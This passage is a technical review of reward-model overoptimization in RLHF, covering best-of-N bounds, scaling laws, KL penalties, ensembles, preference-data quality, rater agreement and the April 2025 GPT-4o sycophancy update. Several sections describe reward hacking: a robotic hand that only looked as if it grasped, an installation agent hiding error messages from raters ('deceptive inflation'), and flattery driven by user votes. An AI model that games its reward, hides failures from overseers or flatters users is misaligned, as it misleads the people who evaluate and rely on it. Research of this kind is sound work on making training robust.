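In the consistency results, the set of actions is fixed while the data grow, so every serious overestimate eventually disappears. If a developer instead trains one reward model and searches more and more responses, the data stay fixed and the search eventually finds a flawed response. If data and search grow together, the outcome depends on $Nq$, where $N$ is the number of responses searched and $q$ is the fraction that are flawed. The best $N$ is about $1/\sqrt q$, or 100 when one response in 10,000 is flawed. Making flaws 100 times rarer therefore raises the best $N$ only tenfold.

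In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result for AI systems that pursue a fixed, imperfect objective in a complex environment. Under their conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, but very capable optimization leads to catastrophe. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

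### Low average error with high regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give general bounds for best-of-$N$ sampling. They measure the reward model by its average squared error on responses from the reference policy,

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a))^2\big],$$

and compare the chosen response with those of some good policy. Let $C$ measure how rare that policy's responses are under the reference policy. For example, $C$ is 100 if the good policy always gives a response that the reference policy writes 1% of the time. For rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough $N$, the regret is at most of order

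$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Increasing $N$ shrinks the left-hand term, because the responses are more likely to include a good one, but it raises the right-hand term, because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. Huang and colleagues prove that this increase is unavoidable in the worst case. For every $N$ and every $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, there is a problem with average error at most $\varepsilon$ and regret of at least order $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

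The problem that produces this $\sqrt N$ growth in regret can change with $N$, and on a single fixed problem regret need not grow this way. A simple way to get the growth is to overrate a share $1/N$ of the responses by $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $N=100$, one response in 100 scores 0.1 too high. With $N=10{,}000$, one in 10,000 scores 1 too high, as in the table. In both cases the root-mean-square error is 0.01 and the search has a 63% chance of finding an overrated response.

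As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero with $N$ fixed, the right-hand term vanishes, but the search may still miss the good responses. For the bound to approach zero, $N$ has to grow, but more slowly than $1/\varepsilon^2$. With the best choice of $N$, the bound falls like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so making the average error 1,000 times smaller makes the bound on regret only about 100 times smaller. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-$N$ sampling can't guarantee a faster rate.

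### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in 2022, using GPT-3 models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one this model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then searched for responses that the small models scored highly, and tracked how the large model scored them.

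They described the results in terms of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\eta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\eta\log d),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\eta$ fitted separately for each method. For best-of-$N$ sampling, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\eta)$, and at twice that distance it has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have searched.

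One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten responses, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23. The large model, which served as the "true" reward in this experiment, scored it at 0.48. Of 100 responses, the small model scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, while the large model scored it at −0.34. Of 30,000, the small model scored an answer about a pothole highest. The large model scored that answer at 0.55, higher than its score for the correct answer, "A sponge".

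Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not help. Gao and colleagues did not find as simple a formula for the effect of data as they did for model size.

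The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fits these results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

### How much improvement a dataset can support

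Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the missing formula for the amount of data. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. A policy sees $M$ comparisons and may move an average KL divergence of at most $K$ from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain $G$ in true reward then satisfies

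$$G\le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The policy has no information about any other responses, so it can do no better than pick the best of these. The maximum of $m$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

The limit rises very slowly with more data. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$, and doubling the data from there adds less than 3%.

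Aouad and colleagues also show how to achieve a gain of order $\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ by choosing about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, this gives a complete ranking of 774 responses. They recommend increasing $K$ in proportion to $\log(pM)$, but the bounds are too far apart for a developer to know where to stop. For 300,000 comparisons and $p=1$, the amount of data starts to limit the gain at a KL divergence somewhere between 6.7 and 13.3. In best-of-$N$ sampling, this corresponds to between about 2,100 and 1.6 million responses.

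Another theorem covers noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The upper bound stays the same, and a gain of the same order is still achievable, with a constant that depends on the amount of noise. The proof ranks the chosen responses by counting wins and shows that the loss from noise goes to zero as the data grow. However, the proof's bound on this loss shrinks extremely slowly. If the noise scale equals $\sigma$, the bound falls below $\sigma$ only at around $10^{70}$ comparisons. The theorem supports the form of the scaling law but can't be used to predict results for real datasets.

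In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from them. The data contained 300 comparisons for each of up to 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues then searched up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true reward across all amounts of search. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$.

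The slow growth is therefore well supported, but its square-root form is less certain. With noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$ for the two larger models, but neither fit clearly better for the smallest. With noisy labels, the fits explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, less than the 97% to 99% reported in the paper's abstract. The peaks are also a best case, because finding them required the true reward, which no developer has.

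These results confirm the early part of the 2022 curves, where the gain grows like $\sqrt K$, and show how the peak depends on data. They do not explain the decline after the peak. In the theory, the gain reaches a ceiling instead of declining, because the proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the data. Picking the highest such score never reduces the average true reward, and a response unlike any in the data gets only an average score. Trained reward models do not score responses this way and can give unfamiliar ones very high scores.

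### KL limits and pessimistic search

A KL penalty limits the search but doesn't remove the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates a response by $e$, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective makes that response $\exp(e/\beta)$ times as likely as it would be under the true reward, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Here $\beta$ is the penalty weight. For an error of 0.5, this factor is 1.6 at $\beta=1$ and 148 at $\beta=0.1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the loss in true reward from this reweighting and describes it as growing exponentially as the penalty weakens. The exponential growth can't continue indefinitely, because the loss can't exceed the range of the true reward.

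In the example with one flawed response in 10,000, the average true reward is 0.90 at $\beta=0.1$, 0.98 at $\beta=0.01$ and 0.50 at $\beta=0.0001$. A KL penalty therefore works well if we know the right $\beta$. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early in their experiments. At a given KL divergence, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

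The example also caps scores at 1. Without a cap, a KL limit can fail completely. For example, a policy could copy the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise give one worthless response that the reference policy writes with probability $10^{-12}$. Its KL divergence would be only 0.22. If scoring errors follow a normal distribution, a response that rare might score seven standard deviations too high, which would raise the policy's average score by 0.07 standard deviations. If errors larger than $t$ instead have probability $1/t^2$, the response might score a million too high and raise the average by 10,000.

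In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high scores but are no more useful than the reference policy. When errors are light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, so the failure is more a risk with future rewards than a problem found in those models.

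Huang and colleagues replace best-of-$N$ sampling with a method that applies a chi-squared penalty while choosing among responses. For rewards between 0 and 1, the method makes a response at most about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, however many responses it draws. With the right $\beta$, its regret is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, the best any method can guarantee.

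They tested the new method on school mathematics problems with the language model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 sampling lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with giving a single response, while the new method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 sampling raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method raised it by 12.4%. The new method's caution therefore seems to matter most when the reward model is poor. The tests used the best $\beta$ for each case, which a developer would have to find by checking responses against some known correct answers.

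### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. Taking the lowest of their scores is a rough version of pessimistic maximum likelihood for neural networks. If each of five models independently has a 10% chance of overrating a response, all five overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. But when a shared flaw makes all five overrate the same response, the lowest score is also too high.

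*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2022 setup with five reward models and 25% of the labels reversed. Using the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models, prevented any decline in true reward in best-of-$N$ sampling up to 12,500 responses. The final true reward was about 75% higher than with a single model. Simply averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization.

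In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles reduced the decline but stopped it only with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the policy's quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced quality noticeably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found errors that ensembles could not fix because every member made them. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately instead of differing only in the final training on comparisons, but the problem remained. The theory of Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains this pattern for ensembles that average their members' scores. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all possible reward models, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ models. If that average is biased, adding models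 makes the result more stable but does not remove the bias.

### New comparisons during training

Fresh comparisons can correct errors that the search has already exposed. The 2022 formula gives a prediction for this. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model at each step and the same constants throughout, the gain becomes

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\eta\log\frac dk\Big)=d(\alpha-\eta\log d)+\eta\,d\log k .$$

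A second round adds $0.69\,\eta d$, a third $0.41\,\eta d$ and a fourth $0.29\,\eta d$, so each round helps less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar pattern over four rounds, again using a large reward model in place of people. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the true reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, the true reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

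Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. But training it on only the newest ones also prevented the collapse, so the improvement did not come just from having more data. Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round also helped, since policies that had already overoptimized rarely recovered.

Collecting new labels in every batch does not always prevent collapse. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons, yet earlier versions of this approach eventually collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented this. Their full method also selects the pair of responses whose comparison outcome is most uncertain under an ensemble. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000.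 They project a 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency at a million comparisons, but this extends the fitted curves well beyond the data. The raters were also simulated and followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, unlike real people.

New comparisons correct the reward model only where the labels are right. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments omit a second kind of overoptimization, which comes from the difference between what labelers choose and what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. People who judge from the same misleading view will keep preferring that behavior, however many new comparisons they make.

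## What larger preference datasets improve in practice and what they leave unchanged

Unlike the error with the robotic hand, many errors do shrink as preference datasets grow. Recent experiments are large enough to show which ones.

### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. That is 50 times the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues, and the preferences came from people instead of a model. Each pair contains two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes counts as preferred. The reward models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and saw each pair once. Their test losses changed in different ways as the data grew:

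| Kind of test | What the tests contain | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | well-written answers that contain errors or miss the question | loss fell at every model size |
| Objective | math, code and knowledge questions with known answers | loss fell consistently for the 72B model; the 7B model improved on some tests and got worse on others; the 1.5B model did not improve |
| Subjective | choices by chatbot users, trained raters or GPT-4 | no improvement at any model size |

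The subjective result could come partly from how the tests measure error. The Bradley-Terry loss penalizes overconfidence as well as wrong rankings. A reward model that agrees with 65% of the labels has a loss of 0.65 if it predicts each choice with 65% confidence and 0.87 if it predicts each with 90% confidence, although the rankings are the same. But Wang and colleagues also rescaled the scores to fit each test set and corrected for length and formatting. After these adjustments, the 72B model mostly did better than the 7B model, but more training data still did not help.

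Voters tended to prefer longer answers, and early in training the models exaggerated this preference. They were right on 82% of held-out pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs in which voters preferred the shorter one. The first figure stayed about the same during training, while the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The models' predictions still depended on length more than the votes did, but the gap shrank. More data can correct a reward model's exaggeration of the voters' preference for longer answers, but can't remove the preference itself, because it is in the labels.

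The apparent benefit of training on more pairs also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to choose among 256 responses and had AI judges grade the choices on two benchmarks. The 72B model's choices scored best on AlpacaEval after 600,000 training pairs, but kept improving on Arena-Hard up to 10 million. The Arena-Hard judge is instructed to value concise answers, while the AlpacaEval judge is not and tends to favor long ones.

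Training first on forum votes helped most when few ordinary labels were available for later training. With 7,000 labeled comparisons, starting from the forum-trained model raised a 7B reward model's accuracy on one adversarial test from 79% to 87%. With 800,000 labeled comparisons, it raised accuracy from 83% to 86%. Results also varied by forum. When Wang and colleagues trained on 800,000 pairs from a single site, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84% for Stack Exchange, 77% for Reddit and 69% for Quora. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone gave 83%.

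### Label quality against quantity

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs, checked them, and kept 26 million. In an experiment with an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

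People checked only a small part of the data. Language models labeled more pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples, and reward models trained on these labels helped filter the rest. Human checking helped most. In a single-round test, it raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1.

The information and tools given to raters also made a large difference. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what each task required increased the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol that included search engines, AI assistants and running code increased it to 3.2 points. Human raters who only read two responses and pick one may therefore add little more than AI raters do.

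Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of pairs that had failed the checks and added these pairs to the training data, which improved the results further. Reversing random labels would not help, so many of the rejected labels must have been wrong.

Filtering by agreement works well only if the two judges make different mistakes. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a large language model judge 109,000 pairs, kept those on which it agreed with the original label, and trained on about 55,000 of them. Suppose the labels and the language model are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and about 6% of the remaining labels are wrong. If they are wrong about the same pairs, the filter removes nothing and 20% of the labels are still wrong.

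Careful data selection can improve accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that varies style and substance separately. In its hard pairs, the worse answer has the more attractive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a 9B model trained on an earlier, much smaller Skywork dataset got 88% of the easy pairs right but only 42% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. It also reports that the model Liu and colleagues trained on the most data got 94% of the hard pairs right. Accuracy also depends on the underlying language model. With the same 26 million pairs, an 8B reward model built on Llama 3.1 got 87% of the hard pairs right and one built on Qwen3 got 70%.

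### Results on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. A separate set of questions has several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." For these, the model must score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one right answer over another.

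These are some of the strongest published results under the official scoring:

| Model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, with reversed pairs | 86.5 | 87.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 97.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit 72B | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
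| Claude Opus 4 as a judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

All five models date from 2025, but Skywork-Reward-V2's score of 84.1 still ranked second in a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page lists results for 188 models and marks the benchmark as not saturated. Precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", remain hard for small models. In November, *BiArbiter* (2026) introduced a 4B model that scored 95.6 on detecting off-topic answers but 44.4 on precise instructions.

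Chen and colleagues write that *RightDiff* surpasses all open reward models, but they don't compare it with Skywork-Reward-V2. On RM-Bench, the *RightDiff* model scores 76.1, while the Skywork model built on the same Qwen3-8B scores 82.6. The *RightDiff* result is still notable because the model was trained on 55,000 pairs, compared with 26 million for the Skywork model.

More preference data can also make a model worse at things the data do not cover. *VERA* (2026) describes AI judges adapted with public judgments and chatbot users' preferences, without a separate safety objective. On RewardBench 2, safety accuracy fell from 81% to 50% for an 8B judge and from 81% to 57% for a 14B judge, while accuracy on the other five parts improved.

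A large general dataset doesn't show what a particular user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences, and no model scored above 76% on any of its three topic groups. Skywork-Reward-V2 8B scored between 67% and 72%, and an older 7B reward model beat it on two of the three.

### From benchmark score to trained policy

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model will work. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions about mathematics, code, general knowledge and other subjects. The average quality of a model's choices had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score.

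Benchmark scores predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Weak reward models produced weak policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all, because they were built on a different base model from the policy's. Training the reward model on different prompts from the policy's also hurt performance. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a good reward model's recipe to train one from their own base model, instead of downloading the top scorer.

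Similarly, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. One reason, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, although some mistakes do not harm training and a few even help. Weighting errors by their expected harm usually improved the correlation with the trained policy's quality, but the correlation could still be weak.

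In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before choosing a response. The models scored 87.9% and 88.5% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8B policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with the first model and collapsed with the second.

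They attribute the difference to correct choices made for bad reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it uses bullet points. This happened in 20% of the first model's correct choices and 37% of the second's. Comparing two models can't establish the cause. The measure also has a built-in bias, since Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and was used to judge which assessments matched them. Its own rate of bad reasons was the lowest, at 1.7%.

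### Random errors and shared bias

More labels reduce the effect of random mistakes. Suppose that the better of two answers would win a comparison with probability $p$, but a share $f$ of the labels is reversed at random. The recorded probability is then

$$\tfrac12+(1-2f)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

If fewer than half the labels are reversed, the better answer still wins more often than not. When 20% are reversed, the gap between its win rate and one half shrinks to 60% of its original size, so identifying the better answer takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons.

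More data helped in Aouad and colleagues' noisy experiments even though 33.6% of the labels differed from the ranking by true reward. Most of these errors were on pairs with similar true rewards, where choosing the worse option loses little reward.

Averaging can still take more labels than developers usually collect. Lee (2026) found in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that most comparisons in large human preference datasets have small margins. If the better system wins 52% of the time, a majority vote needs about 1,700 independent judgments to identify it with 95% confidence. An evaluation with 200 judgments that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one.

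A bias that raters share has the opposite effect. Suppose that raters prefer the worse of two answers 55% of the time, perhaps because it sounds more confident. If they judge independently, more labels make the wrong conclusion more certain:

| Number of labels | Chance that the majority favors the better answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 11 | 37% |
| 101 | 16% |
| 1,001 | 0.07% |

If raters choose the better answer only 45% of the time, the estimated reward difference approaches $\log(0.45/0.55)=-0.20$, so the better answer scores lower. With 1,001 labels in the expected proportions, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to −0.08. With 10,001, it runs from about −0.24 to −0.16. The additional labels make the estimate more precise but don't correct its sign. Testing on held-out labels from the same raters would not reveal the error, because a reward model that scores the worse answer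 higher predicts those labels best.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that labelers may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent labels can also be biased in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were purely random, removing these raters would mostly make the averages noisier, not shift them this much.

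### How often raters agree

Agreement between raters varies widely with the task. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement on pairs of legal answers, based on a blind check of 5% of its data. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% for general prompts, compared with 60% to 75% in earlier work. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports only 56% agreement on which of two arguments was more persuasive. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the replies.

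Published agreement figures can look higher because researchers have removed disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) computed weighted Cohen's kappa from the individual labels in two datasets and found 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In MultiPref, raters had diverging preferences on about 39% of the pairs.

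By contrast, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports agreement of 0.84 after keeping the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs with widely spread labels. Removing ties raised it to 0.88. Both figures cover only the labels that remained, so they overstate how often two people would agree on a new pair. Quality control can also improve the judgments themselves. In the original *HelpSteer2* (2024) ratings, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation.

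*ResponseRank* (2025) treats the level of agreement among annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is. On MultiPref, it needed about 30% fewer pairs than ordinary Bradley-Terry training to reach the same RewardBench 2 score.

High agreement between raters does not rule out a shared bias. If every rater independently picks the better answer with probability $q$, two of them agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. This is 80% when $q$ is either 0.89 or 0.11, so raters who are usually wrong in the same way can agree as often as raters who are usually right. The same problem affects AI raters, which agreed with each other more than 90% of the time in *TaP*. Finding a shared bias requires an outside check, such as a known answer or a rater with more information.

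### Raters who see only part of what happened

Sometimes raters judge sensibly but see too little of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who form beliefs about what they can't see and choose according to the value they expect. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction to discard error messages, so a failed step can leave the same empty log as a step it never tried.

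In a simplified version with invented numbers, an optional installation step is worth 1 if it succeeds, −2 if it fails and 0 if the agent skips it. It succeeds half the time, and success always appears in the log. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure, and so values the empty log at $0.1\times(-2)=-0.2$.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
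|---|---|---|
| Skips the step | 0 | −0.2 |
| Tries it and shows errors | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tries it and hides errors | −0.5 | 0.4 |

With enough comparisons, a reward model learns exactly how the rater values each log, and a policy trained on it will try the step and hide the errors, even though the best policy would skip the step. Making the rater more suspicious does not solve the problem. If the rater thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability $h$, the average value to the rater is $0.5-h$ for hiding errors, $-2h$ for skipping the step, and $-0.5$ for showing errors. Hiding errors looks best for every $h$ below 1, because the rater's suspicion also counts against an agent that skipped the step.

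Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. They also describe the reverse, overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to make its good work more visible. Showing raters the full record would fix the problem in the installation example without more labels.

### Judging a decision instead of its reward

Preferences can also depend on something other than the reward in the behavior that people compare. When people compare stretches of behavior, the usual model assumes that they prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by the regret of a stretch:

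$$\text{regret}=V(\text{start})-\big(\text{reward collected}+V(\text{end})\big),$$

where $V$ is the highest total reward that the agent can still obtain from a state.

Suppose a delivery robot is five blocks from its destination and receives a reward of −1 for each block it drives. In one clip it drives three blocks toward the destination, and in another it drives three blocks away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the robot ends the first clip two blocks from its destination and the second clip eight blocks from it. The regrets are 0 and 6, and most people would prefer the first clip. In a small delivery game, Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted people's choices better than total reward did.

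If a developer fits the usual model to such choices, the learned reward for driving toward the destination will be higher than for driving away, although both have the same true reward. More comparisons make this estimate more precise, but it still measures the quality of the decision, not the true reward. A system that takes the highest-scoring action in each state can still choose correctly, since the best decision has the lowest regret. But if it treats the scores as the true reward for each move, it may plan badly in a new setting, such as after the destination changes.

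The two models agree when people compare whole responses to the same prompt, because nothing follows the response and the difference in regret is just the difference in reward. They can differ when people compare single replies within a long conversation or parts of an agent's work.

### Thumbs-up votes and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, explains what went wrong.

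The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

Users cast these votes on single answers, not pairs, and many users never vote. A thumbs-up can mean that the answer was correct, that it was pleasant or that the question was easy. A pairwise comparison holds the question fixed, but people may still prefer the more flattering answer.

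More data can make both the main reward and the reward from votes more accurate, but the developer still has to choose how much the votes count. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main reward and 0.5 lower on the reward from votes. If the developer multiplies the vote reward by a weight $w$ and adds it to the main reward, the flattering answer wins whenever $w$ exceeds 0.6.

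OpenAI's usual tests did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial was not an independent check because it also measured what users liked.

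### Human comparisons beside AI feedback and automatic checks

Preference labels now come from AI feedback and programs that check a task's result, as well as from ordinary annotators and experts, according to the July 2026 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*. A program can rank a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one, or code that passes its tests above code that fails. These labels avoid raters' preference for long or confident answers, but they cover only what the program checks.

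Many requests have no such check. Lai and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese AI company StepFun, still call RLHF indispensable for these requests. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba added their forum-trained reward model to the company's RLHF process and report gains of 4% to 8% on internal tests.

Human labelers have moved toward work that needs expertise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains about 40,000 human-labeled samples. Specialists labeled more than half of them, in science, code and languages other than English. In 2026, *R-Align* and *RightDiff* both trained on this dataset together with other preference data, including mathematics and code pairs.

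In both projects, AI models wrote the explanations that the reward models learned from. For *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro combined the reviews of several human raters into one reference explanation. For *RightDiff*, a Qwen model explained its own choice without seeing the label, and the researchers discarded the explanation if the choice did not match the label. A few tens of thousands of human judgments can thus determine which parts of a much larger body of AI-written feedback enter training, and any bias in those judgments passes into the training data.
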